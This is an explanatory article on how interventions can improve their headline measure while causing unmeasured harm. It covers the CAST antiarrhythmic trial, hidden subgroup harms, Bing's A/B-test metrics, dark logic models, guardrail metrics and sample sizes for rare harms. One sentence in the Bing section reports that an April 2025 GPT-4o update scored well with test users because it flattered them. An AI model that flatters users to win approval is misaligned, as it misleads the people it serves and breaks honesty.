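# Detecting unmeasured harms from interventions that improve their primary outcome

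## How an intervention can improve its main measure and still do harm

An intervention is a change made in the hope of a better result, such as a new drug, a public policy or a change to a website. People usually judge it mainly by one measure, such as blood pressure for a blood-pressure pill or sales for a redesigned shop page. That measure can improve while the intervention injures some of the people who receive it, or harms everyone slightly in a way that nobody checked. Medicine has the longest record of such cases and most of the methods for finding them. Companies that experiment on their own websites have more recently met the same problem and developed their own methods.

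Both fields rely on the randomised trial. Investigators randomly assign people to groups, give one group the intervention and another a comparison (in drug trials often a placebo, an inert copy of the drug), and compare the results. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to the standard checklist for reporting trials, that random assignment balances the groups on the traits that affect the result, including traits nobody knows about. An A/B test is a randomised trial of two versions of an online product. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version or the changed one, and the user sees that version on every visit during the test.

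Before a trial starts, its investigators name a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge whether the intervention works. They recruit enough people to have a good chance of detecting a change in that outcome, but usually not in others. At the end, they normally report an average effect, the mean difference in the outcome between people who got the intervention and people who did not. When the result people care about is rare or slow to appear, investigators often measure a surrogate outcome instead, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks or tumour size in place of survival. Once a product is in use, its headline metric is the measure its owners judge it by in practice, whether or not a trial named it.

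A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait they had before the intervention, such as being over 75. (The trait has to come first because the intervention can affect any trait acquired later.) An adverse event is any bad occurrence in a person who received an intervention, so a broken leg counts in a trial of a headache pill. The intervention need not have caused the event, according to the glossary to the international guideline on good clinical practice, which the Global Health Training Centre reproduces. Investigators count all adverse events and then compare the groups in the trial, because they often can't tell what caused a single event. Whether an event counts as a harm depends on the trial. Hopewell and colleagues point out that a heart attack is a possible harm in a trial of painkillers for arthritis, but in a trial of aspirin for people at risk of heart disease it is the outcome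 the drug is meant to prevent.

A signal is a pattern in the data that suggests harm but has not yet been confirmed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, defines signals more broadly in *Questions & answers on signal management*. Its definition includes unexpected benefits and requires the information to be likely enough to be true to justify checking.

Harm can go unnoticed in four ways. It may affect an outcome that nobody measured. It may affect a minority of recipients while the majority's gains improve the average. It may occur after measurement stops. Or it may affect people who never received the intervention, so nobody collected data on them.

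### Harm on an outcome nobody measured

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many ventricular premature beats, extra heartbeats out of step with the regular rhythm, were unusually likely to die suddenly. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the increase in the risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would also prevent the deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three of them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic rhythm disorders, although no trial had shown that they saved lives. Eventually more than 200,000 people a year in the United States took them. The cardiologist Mike Lauer, writing for the US National Institutes of Health in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*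 (2018), recalls that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious.

The trial the sceptics wanted went ahead, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes an unusual first step in which every candidate knowingly took a study drug. The investigators randomised only those who tolerated it and whose premature beats fell by at least 80%. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, of whom 1,727 had passed this stage. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate measure, premature beats, in everyone who entered the randomised comparison. Some then took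 the active drug and the rest a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final analysis, published in 1991, covered 432 patients on encainide, 323 on flecainide and 743 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives its totals after an average of ten months as 63 deaths among the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent sudden death, but it accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

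Tracking nonfatal problems would have done little to reveal the harm, because fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks occurred about equally often in the two groups. Someone who tracked those events and the heartbeat recordings, but not deaths, would have concluded that the drugs worked and were reasonably safe.

CAST's primary outcome was sudden cardiac death, and its secondary outcome was death from all causes, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. Doctors and regulators had missed the harm in earlier years, when they judged the drugs by heartbeat recordings. Moricizine stayed in the trial after the other two drugs were dropped, but the investigators later stopped that part too because of excess deaths. *Preliminary report* left open whether CAST's finding applied to other patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that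 doctors later extended it to heart conditions that CAST never studied.

A drug can remove a warning sign and still make the outcome worse because, as Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Premature beats were correlated with sudden death, but to be a surrogate they had to meet a much stronger condition, that a drug's effect on them predicts its effect on deaths. This condition can fail because the surrogate is a by-product of the disease and plays no part in causing the outcome, or because the disease causes the outcome through several paths and the drug blocks only one. The possibility Fleming and DeMets consider most important is that the drug also has unintended effects on the body that are unrelated to the disease. They admit that for most of their cases, including CAST, they can only speculate about which of these happened.

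Their other examples show that the problem extends beyond one class of drug. Milrinone, a treatment for heart failure, improved the heart's output and let patients exercise more, which matters to patients in its own right. In a placebo-controlled trial, 29% of patients who took it died, compared with 23% of those given the placebo. Nobody could weigh the drug's real benefit against this harm until researchers had counted deaths.

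The cholesterol trials of the time are harder to interpret because they tested diets, hormones and several types of drug. Across 50 of them, treatment cut cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, for a net increase of 1% in deaths overall. It is hard to judge any one treatment from these pooled results. A later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, found that it reduced deaths by 30%. Trials had to count deaths to show that cholesterol was a fair guide to simvastatin's effects but a poor guide to those of some earlier treatments.

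### Harm that the average hides

A trial can measure exactly the right outcome and still miss harm to a minority. Suppose that a bad event, say a stroke, befalls 2% of people. An intervention raises the rate to 3% in a tenth of them and lowers it to 1.8% in everyone else. The new overall rate is

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1.8% = 0.30% + 1.62% = 1.92%.

The overall rate has improved from 2.00% to 1.92%. In a population of 100,000 the numbers look like this:

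| | People | Events without the intervention | Events with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenth whom it harms | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 | −180 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,920 | −80 |

A trial large enough to detect so small a difference would correctly show that this intervention improves the average outcome, even though it raises the risk by half for one person in ten. A still larger trial would only estimate the same average more precisely.

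More generally, if risk rises by *h* for a fraction *p* of people and falls by *b* for the rest, the overall change is *p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *b*. Overall risk falls as long as *h* is smaller than *b* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. For example, if a tenth of people are harmed and risk falls by 0.2 percentage points for the others, the harmed group's risk could rise from 2% to almost 3.8% and overall risk would still fall. The average can hide a larger harm to each person when fewer people are harmed. If only one person in a hundred is harmed, the same benefit to the others can offset a rise of nearly 20 points.

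Finding the susceptible subgroup is useful even to someone who cares only about the total number of events. Treating everyone prevents 80 events, but if a doctor can recognise the susceptible tenth in advance, by age or a blood test, she can treat only the other nine tenths and reduce the total to 1,820, a hundred fewer than if everyone were treated. One dengue vaccine, for example, reduced disease overall but raised the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the infection. When no known trait identifies the susceptible people, doctors still face a hard choice between preventing 80 events overall and sparing the susceptible tenth from harm. Even afterwards, no one can tell which individuals the intervention hurt, since about 200 of the 300 people in the harmed group who had the event would have had it anyway.

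### Harm that comes later, or to someone else

Trials often end before a harm has had time to emerge fully. Hopewell and colleagues note that randomised trials usually lack both the numbers and the length of follow-up to estimate harms adequately, mostly because of cost. Investigators plan a trial's size and duration around the primary outcome, and surrogates appeal to them in large part because they allow smaller, shorter trials. A drug that changes a laboratory value within three months may need only a three-month trial, even if patients will take it for twenty years. Fleming and DeMets worry most about preventive treatment, which healthy people may take for many years, because a rare late injury can outweigh a benefit that most of them would never have needed. In CAST, ten months was long enough to detect the harm because the drugs killed quickly.

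Harm to people outside the trial is even harder to detect, because running the trial for longer doesn't reveal it. An antibiotic may cure the patient but leave resistant bacteria that later infect a neighbour who isn't in the study. In online experiments, the people harmed may also be in the comparison group. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper from the team that ran such tests at Microsoft, states the usual assumption that users are independent, meaning that the version one person sees doesn't affect anyone else. If a messaging app makes it easier to send invitations in bulk, senders become more active and the metric rises, but the unwanted messages reach users of both versions, as well as people who don't use the app. A randomised comparison detects only harm that differs between its groups, so it misses the harm these messages do equally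 to both.

### A metric that rises because the product got worse

In the cases so far, the harm and the improvement in the measure had different causes. Sometimes the harm itself causes the improvement. Kohavi and colleagues describe an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's executives were then tracking its progress by its share of all queries and by revenue, so the bug improved two of the company's main measures.

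When a search engine's results get worse, people who don't find what they want search again, which adds queries. They also click more on the advertisements, which look more relevant beside bad results, and this raises revenue. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while before customers go elsewhere. The harm also comes after measurement ends, because most of the users who leave would do so after an ordinary A/B test was over.

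Their remedy was to take the query count apart. The number of distinct queries in a month is the product of three quantities:

users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session,

where a session is a spell of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users cannot serve as a measure in an A/B test, because the experimenters themselves fix how many people see each version. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling. Fewer may mean quick success, or that people have given up, so Kohavi and colleagues want this number to fall only on condition that users complete their task. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise when people are satisfied, since satisfied people come back. They made it a key component of the criterion by which Bing judged its tests, and advised against using revenue per user without other constraints. Sessions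 per user is still a surrogate, of course. The step from a better experience to more users over the long run is one that they openly call an assumption.

A big jump in a metric can be genuine. Kohavi's later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which has the same title as the paper, describes a new ad layout on Bing that set off an automatic alarm because revenue looked too high. The team suspected a fault such as double billing, but the 12% increase was real, held up in repeated tests, and came without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Revenue rose in both of these Bing cases, so the people running the tests needed another measure to tell whether something had broken. User approval can mislead in much the same way. OpenAI found that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which did well with test users, flattered them.

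### Never recorded, or recorded and not analysed

A trial can miss a harm because the investigators never collected data on it, or because they collected the data but never compared the groups on it. In both cases the harm is in effect unmeasured, but the two problems need largely different remedies.

If nobody recorded an outcome, no later analysis can recover it. Researchers have to add the measurement before the next trial starts, or go back to the participants while they can still be found. If the data exist, it's easier to fix the problem, because researchers only have to analyse them or let others do so. In the stroke example, a trial that recorded everyone's age could reveal a harm to the elderly years later, but it couldn't show who was at risk if susceptibility depended on a gene that nobody tested for. Bing's logs presumably held the data needed to calculate sessions per user, and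 the difficulty was realising that this was the measure to look at.

Hopewell and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting information on harm in drug trials. In systematic assessment, investigators ask every participant about a defined event at set times. In non-systematic assessment, they record whatever participants happen to mention, so a participant who doesn't mention low mood has the same record as one who never had it. Participants also describe symptoms in their own words, so "tired", "no energy" and "sleeping all day" may be counted as three rare complaints instead of one common one. Coding the reports into shared categories helps, as does access to individual participants' records, but neither recovers what participants didn't report.

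Readers of a published trial often can't tell whether "the treatment was well tolerated" means that the researchers searched carefully for harms and found none, or that they didn't search. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials from 2015 and 2016 in four leading medical journals. In 28% of the trials, the authors gave no details of how they had collected data on harm, and in 89% they did not report who had decided whether the drug had caused an adverse event. An overview of 13 earlier reviews found that only 40% of trials defined each harm they addressed.

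Sometimes investigators record and analyse the right outcome but have too few patients to draw a conclusion. The pilot study that preceded CAST compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 100 people. At the death rates CAST later found, there would have been roughly eight deaths in the encainide group and three or four on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. More analysis of the pilot data could not have settled whether encainide increased deaths. That required a trial with several times as many patients, designed from the start to measure deaths.

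## Listing possible harms and setting limits before launch

Anyone who tests an intervention has to think of each serious harm it might cause, choose a way to measure that harm, decide how much worsening to accept, and recruit enough people to detect it. CAST's investigators did this for deaths.

### Working out how an intervention could backfire

People who design a social programme often draw a logic model, a diagram that links what the programme provides to the changes it should cause and the results they hope for. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) proposed that evaluators also draw a dark logic model, which shows how the same programme could do harm. This second diagram needs separate thought because harm doesn't always come from the intended mechanism working in reverse.

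Some harms are paradoxical effects, in which the programme worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. Others are harmful externalities, which affect a different outcome, so a good headline result can hide them completely. Stratil (2024) gives an example from Bangladesh, where new wells replaced polluted surface water and reduced deaths from diarrhoea. The groundwater contained arsenic, and the wells exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful concentrations of it. Counting only diarrhoea deaths would have missed this harm. Anyone who asked beforehand what else changes when a village switches its water supply would have had a reason to test the new water.

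Bonell and colleagues tried their method on a youth programme that one of them had already evaluated. The Young People's Development Programme in England aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Teachers and social workers referred 13- to 15-year-olds they thought were at risk, and youth workers gave them extra lessons, sport, arts and mentoring. The evaluators compared 1,637 young people at 27 programme sites with 1,087 at 27 similar sites without the programme. Girls on the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies, and more than twice as many participants played truant. Because the sites weren't randomly assigned and many participants dropped out, the evaluators concluded only that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful. They thought of possible causes too late to collect the data needed to test them.

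A dark logic model for this programme could start with the people who deliver it. The government set targets for recruiting and keeping participants and focused less on whether sites followed the programme's design. A manager short of recruits therefore had a reason to look for teenagers who had to attend, and some schools did send pupils on day release. Those pupils missed their normal lessons and may have concluded that their teachers saw them as troublemakers. They also spent their days with other teenagers who took risks and could encourage them to do the same.

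Evaluators can then look at similar interventions, ideally some that worked and some that did harm. For example, CAS-Carrera, an American programme that earlier research had found effective, did not select teenagers by whether they seemed likely to take risks, while several programmes that did had made things worse. Evaluators can also talk to local staff. An early conversation with site managers in the programme being evaluated might have revealed that they were anxious about their targets, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to fund work they already did.

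Each of these suspicions points to something the evaluators could have recorded from the start:

| How the programme could backfire | What to record |
|---|---|
| Schools send pupils in place of normal lessons | Who referred each pupil, and how many lessons the pupil missed |
| Pupils feel that they have been labelled as troublemakers | How pupils think their teachers see them |
| Risk-taking teenagers influence each other | Friendships and attitudes to risk, before and during the programme |
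| Sites chase targets and neglect the content | What each site actually delivered |

Bonell and colleagues knew the result when they did this exercise, which makes it look easier than it is. Evaluators reasoning the same way before launch would also list plausible harms that never occur. Each extra measurement costs money and takes participants' time, and testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. Evaluators therefore have to choose the most likely or most serious harms, and they will miss some.

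Some teams have since built dark logic models before they had results. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial of local "alcohol health champions" in England, began with a grid of five categories of harm taken from earlier public health research: direct physical harm, psychological harm, widening inequality, harm to groups (such as stigma), and spending money that could have done more good elsewhere. Working through categories helps because people who are worried about one kind of harm can easily overlook the others. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* applied the method to services that treat patients at home instead of in hospital, and used the model to list questions that research has yet to answer. Schools need this exercise too. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions*, a study of teaching people to think critically about health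 claims, cites a trial in which a British school improvement programme harmed pupils' progress in reading.

Dark logic models were rare when Bonell and colleagues proposed them. They checked 43 study protocols funded by the main British funder of public health evaluations. Fourteen did not mention harm, and another 17 included only a plan to check whether the intended outcomes got worse. Only one included a plan to study how a harm might come about. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration* (Grant, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, 2018) now asks researchers running social and psychological trials to report how they expected the intervention to work, including its potential unintended consequences.

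Two further checks don't depend on theory. Specialists can use a product before launch and try to make it fail, for example by following a medicine's instructions as a confused patient might. Investigators can also interview people who received the intervention in a pilot, since recipients notice effects that nobody thought to list.

### How the question changes the answer

Once investigators have listed possible harms, they need to decide how to ask participants about them. In *Better Ways to Question Patients about Adverse Medical Events* (2006), Bent, Padula and Avins randomised 214 men with enlarged prostates, who had just taken a placebo for a month, to three groups. Two groups answered different open questions about their health, and the third completed a checklist of 53 common complaints. The checklist group reported 238 adverse events, while the other two reported 11 and 14. In the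 checklist group, 77% of the men reported at least one event, compared with 14% and 13% in the other groups.

All of those men were taking a placebo, so no drug caused any of the 238 events. A checklist picks up the aches and poor sleep that people have in an ordinary month, so its results mean little unless a comparison group answers the same list. With a comparison group, the extra reports make a harm easier to detect. Suppose that 20% of people on placebo and 30% of people on a drug have trouble sleeping, and that each group has 300 people. A checklist that found every case would show 60 cases on placebo and 90 on the drug, a difference that chance would rarely produce. An open question that found one case in ten would show 6 and 9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

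Checklists have limits. A long one is tiring, and any checklist can find only the problems listed on it. *How experiences become data*, a study of how researchers questioned participants in two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, found that a checklist drew out more than a general question did. In-depth interviews then uncovered problems that the checklist had missed because people had forgotten them, thought them irrelevant or were afraid to report them. None of the extra information changed which events the trial staff blamed on the drugs. According to the paper, this is only partly reassuring, because pooled data may reveal a pattern that nobody can see in individual cases.

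It is sensible to ask participants an open question, then go through a checklist, and to interview some of them. Practice varies widely, even within one field. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs* surveyed researchers about 39 treatment studies. Twelve combined general and specific questions, ten used only specific ones and seven used only general ones. The wording ranged from "How have you been feeling?", which invites any complaint, to asking a parent whether the drug caused a serious side effect, which requires the parent to work out the cause first.

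Long studies can end up with the least systematic methods of checking for harms. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* reviewed 71 studies of a treatment that stimulates a nerve through the ear. Studies that gave people one to five sessions mostly used structured questions. Long-term studies, whose participants had the most exposure to the treatment, relied mainly on diaries, observation and whatever patients chose to report.

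### Who knows which treatment people are taking

Counts of harm also depend on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who has received which treatment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, started with 10,069 drug trials from 629 pooled analyses. They kept 82 trials, in sets whose trials tested the same drug at the same dose against the same kind of control but differed in whether participants knew what they were taking.

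The odds ratio is the odds of a harm with the drug divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference. Odds ratios in the unblinded trials were on average 0.68 times those in the blinded trials, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.53 to 0.88. At that average, if a drug's odds ratio were 1.5 in blinded trials, it would be about 1.02 in unblinded trials, and a real harm would look like almost no difference.

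The direction is surprising, since people who know they are taking a drug might blame it for more of their symptoms. Xu and colleagues note that knowing the treatment can affect whether people keep taking it, whether they leave the trial and how staff record what happens. The gap was about as large for objective outcomes (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66), so how patients describe their symptoms can't explain all of it. The estimate was also 0.68 when doctors and nurses knew the treatment, though this analysis probably used many of the same trials. In a much larger set of 858 trials, blinding the people who assessed the outcomes made no difference on average.

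The figure of 0.68 is uncertain because only 26 of the 82 trials were unblinded, and Xu and colleagues counted trials that gave no information about blinding as unblinded. The unblinded trials also tended to be larger and older, so something other than blinding may explain part of the gap. Even so, a low count of harms in an unblinded trial is weak evidence of safety.

Many interventions can't be hidden from patients, who know whether they are having therapy or using an app. Investigators can still choose who collects reports of adverse events. *Measurement of Adverse Events in Studies of Digital Health Interventions for Psychosis* found that in trials combining software with a therapist, the therapist often monitored adverse events, although blinded research assistants could have done so. A therapist knows who received the treatment and may well want it to succeed.

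### Putting the plan in writing

In 2004 the CONSORT group extended its checklist for reporting trials to cover harms. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced that extension, changing 13 items of the main checklist and adding three. The changes mostly require authors to report harms as they already report benefits. Authors must state their objectives for both, define the outcomes they chose in advance, and say how and when they measured them. They must also give the follow-up dates for harms, the numbers of people they analysed and the statistical methods they used. Under one of the new items, they must report whether and how they identified outcomes they had not specified in advance, and how they selected the ones they report.

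These rules for writing up a trial are just as useful for planning one. For insomnia, investigators should report which questionnaire they used, when participants filled it in, and whether the result is a change in score or the share of people above a cut-off. They can report these details honestly only if they settled them before seeing the data.

Junqueira and colleagues also advise authors not to call a treatment "safe", because readers may think it causes no harm. Often the word means that the investigators thought the benefits outweighed the harms, at least under the conditions of the trial. The patient representatives who helped write the guidance also objected to "side effect", because they felt it played down harms.

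Compliance has been poor. Thirteen reviews checked 522 trials against the 2004 version, and the share of trials that met each item ranged from 9% to 69%. Trials published after the guidance did only slightly better than earlier ones. Hopewell and colleagues cite an overview of 13 such reviews, in which only 44% of trials made clear how investigators collected information on harms. An older review, *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013), shows how much results depend on which trials are sampled. None of 41 trials of blood-pressure treatments met the standard for defining adverse events, while 59% of 102 drug trials in leading medical journals did.

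Junqueira and colleagues cite research finding that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. The 2025 revision of the main checklist includes an item on how investigators defined and assessed harms, so authors no longer have to look for this requirement in a separate document. It is too early to tell whether they will comply more often.

### Setting a limit on each measure

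After listing possible harms, a team still has to decide what result should stop a launch. Companies that run A/B tests often use guardrail metrics, which a change need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated amount. The company has to set this amount, called the non-inferiority margin, before the test.

There are two ways to check a guardrail. The weaker check passes a change unless it finds a statistically significant worsening, one larger than chance would usually produce. The stronger check, a non-inferiority test, passes the change only if the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin. When there is too little data to tell, a change passes the weaker check but fails the stronger one.

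Suppose 2% of a shop's customers complain, and its owners would accept a rise of up to 0.2 percentage points. Here are three possible results from a test of a new checkout page. The last figures in the third column are 90% confidence intervals, which correspond to testing each direction at the 5% level.

| Customers per version | Complaints, old and new | Change in complaint rate | Significantly worse? | Shown to be within the margin? |
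|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 and 25 | +0.5 points (−0.6 to +1.6) | No | No |
| 200,000 | 4,000 and 4,020 | +0.01 points (−0.06 to +0.08) | No | Yes |
| 200,000 | 4,000 and 4,200 | +0.10 points (+0.03 to +0.17) | Yes | Yes |

In the small test, complaints rose by a quarter and the true rise could be as large as 1.6 points, yet the owners could truthfully report "no significant increase in complaints". In the last row, the new page is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin the owners said they would accept. The decision to launch it depends on whether that margin was sensible.

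The stronger check needs a lot of data. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a guardrail, it is the chance that a harmless change passes. To give a harmless page an 80% chance of passing at this margin, the shop would need about 60,600 customers on each version. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

Harms within the margin can also add up. Ten successive changes that each raised the complaint rate by 0.1 percentage points would take it from 2% to 3%, even though each stayed within a margin of 0.2 points.

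### Spotify's rule for launching a change

A real product test has several guardrails and often several measures of success, and the team has to turn all the results into one decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify, the music streaming company, uses. It recommends launching a change only if the change meets all four of these conditions:

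| Type of metric | Condition for launch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one has significantly improved | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | Every one is shown to be within its margin | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None has significantly worsened | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | No test finds a fault in the experiment | Users split between the versions as planned |

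In the example, the podcast guardrail is meant to catch a change that increases music listening only by drawing people away from podcasts. Spotify also runs the deterioration test on every success and guardrail metric. In the last row of the shop's results, the new page would pass the guardrail test but fail the deterioration test. Schultzberg and colleagues want the deterioration test as a second check because teams choose their own margins, find this difficult, and may set them too wide.

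The rule has to control both false positives and false negatives. A false positive here means launching a change that improves nothing or does unacceptable harm, and a false negative means rejecting a good change. Companies often accept a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that guardrails should not get the usual correction for running many tests, which is to make each test stricter to limit false positives.

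A change meets the first condition if it improves any one success metric, so each extra metric gives an ineffective change another chance to pass by luck. With five success metrics, Spotify therefore tests each at the 1% level instead of 5%. Guardrails can stay at the 5% level because a change must pass every one. If a change worsens one guardrail metric by the full margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and adding more guardrails can't raise its chance of passing them all.

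The danger with guardrails is that good changes fail. If ten guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, the chance that a harmless change passes them all is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or less than 11%. Almost nine times in ten, at least one guardrail would block a change that did nothing wrong. A team that saw this happen repeatedly might well stop taking its guardrails seriously.

The solution is to raise the power of each test. If β is the accepted risk of rejecting a good change and there are *G* guardrails, Schultzberg and colleagues allow each guardrail a false negative risk of only β/(*G* + 1). They add one because the change must also pass the success condition, and each success metric gets the same power. With ten guardrails and a β of 20%, each test needs about 98.2% power. In the shop example, this raises the required sample from 60,600 to about 137,000 customers per version. The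 correction protects against the worst case, in which the guardrails are independent, so it gives more power than necessary when they tend to move together.

Deterioration and quality tests can only block a launch, so they never add false positives. They do add false alarms, and the rule limits these by dividing a total allowance, α₋, equally among all such tests. The remaining tests then need a little more power to compensate, and the false negative risk allowed for each becomes

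(β − α₋) / [(1 − α₋)(*G* + 1)].

This works only if α₋ is smaller than β. Otherwise, false alarms alone could lead to good changes being rejected as often as β allows, however many users the test had.

Schultzberg and colleagues tested the rule on 100,000 simulated experiments per setting, each with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality tests. When the change was good and all the metrics were independent, a team that made no corrections launched it 25.5% of the time. Correcting only for false positives raised this to 32.3%, and the full method raised it to 85.9%, above the 80% target. When the change had no effect on any metric, the full method launched it less than 5% of the time under every pattern of correlation they tried. Without corrections, the launch rate reached 11.3% under one pattern.

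These figures show that the arithmetic works, but not that a team has chosen the right metrics or margins. The deterioration tests also have the same weakness as the shop's small test: finding no worsening does not prove that there was none. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge this but use the tests anyway because they don't require a margin, so a company can apply them automatically to every experiment and catch at least the large regressions. They also report that teams leave some metrics out of the guardrails because the required sample would be too big. A team that still consults those metrics informally when it decides runs the same risks without knowing how large they are.

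The main alternative to setting a limit for each harm is a single combined criterion, such as the one Bing built around sessions per user. Schultzberg and colleagues object that a good combined measure requires long research and wide agreement within a company, and that one measure may not suit a business with many different products. A combined score can also let a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. It may be reasonable to trade music minutes for podcast minutes, but few people would accept more injuries in exchange for more sales.

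### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

The shop's complaints were fairly common, but many of the harms that matter most are much rarer, and even a large trial may include no cases of them.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to 1,500 people and none of them has liver failure. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk reasonably compatible with this result is the value of *p* that makes that chance 5%. For small risks, this value is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here it is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. At that risk, about 2,000 of every million people who took the drug would have liver failure.

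By the same rule, investigators need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. But a single case is weak evidence that the drug caused it if the condition also occurs without the drug.

To show that a drug raises the risk of something that already happens, investigators need enough cases to compare two groups. If the risk is *p*₁ without the drug and *p*₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

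*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 from 80% power. For a doubling from 1 to 2 per 1,000, this gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. The table shows how the number grows as the harm gets rarer.

| Risk without and with the intervention | People per group | Expected cases in each group |
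|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 1 and 2 per 1,000 | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 1 and 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |

In every row, detecting a doubling takes about 60 or 70 expected cases in total, so the size of the trial depends on how many people it takes to produce them. Smaller increases require much larger trials. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 would take about 78,000 people per group.

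A popular website can reach these numbers in days, but few drug trials ever do. Investigators can get more cases from the same number of people by recruiting those at higher risk, but Junqueira and colleagues point out that trials often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other treatments. Investigators can also combine related harms into one outcome, such as all cardiovascular events, as Hopewell and colleagues mention. This helps if the intervention affects most of the events in the group, but if it raises only one of them, the others add noise and can hide the increase.

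When none of this produces enough cases, researchers can combine several trials if each one defined and recorded the harm in a compatible way. This is a good reason to list a rare harm even when the trial is far too small to detect it. Researchers can also state in the protocol which harms the trial could detect and how large they would have to be, so that nobody mistakes a lack of recorded cases for evidence that the harm doesn't occur.

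## Searching many outcomes for harm

Participants in a trial will have problems that investigators didn't list in advance, however careful the list. A single trial may record several hundred kinds of unplanned adverse event, as de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*. Some will be more common in the treated group because of the treatment, and others by chance. Analysts need to search all of them and detect the real harms without raising too many false alarms.

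### One intervention, many outcomes

Epidemiologists usually study the effect of one exposure, such as a drug or a habit, on one outcome. In *Outcome-wide Epidemiology*, VanderWeele (2017) proposed that they more often estimate an exposure's effects on many outcomes at once. He thought this especially important for exposures that improve some outcomes and worsen others.

One paper reported, for example, that divorce helps people lose weight. In *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018) find this plausible, since newly single people may want to date again. But they call it "almost beside the point" given how much divorce harms other parts of people's lives.

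They designed their method mainly for studies that follow people without randomising them. Researchers measure the exposure, then many outcomes some time later, and fit the same kind of equation to each outcome *k*:

expected outcome *k* = α*ₖ* + β*ₖ* × exposure + γ*ₖ* × earlier traits.

Analysts want to estimate βₖ, the effect of the exposure on outcome k. The earlier traits include age, income and health, and ideally each outcome measured before the exposure. Controlling for them helps separate the effect of a divorce from differences between people who divorce and people who don't. In a randomised trial, analysts can compare the groups directly on every outcome.

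Without randomisation, some trait that nobody measured could still explain a result. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore report an E-value for each outcome. If the exposure multiplies a risk by *RR*, the E-value is

*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)).

The E-value for a doubled risk is 3.41. An unmeasured trait could explain away the doubling only if it were linked to both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of about 3.41 each, beyond the measured traits. A 10% increase in risk has an E-value of only 1.43, so a much weaker unmeasured trait could account for it.

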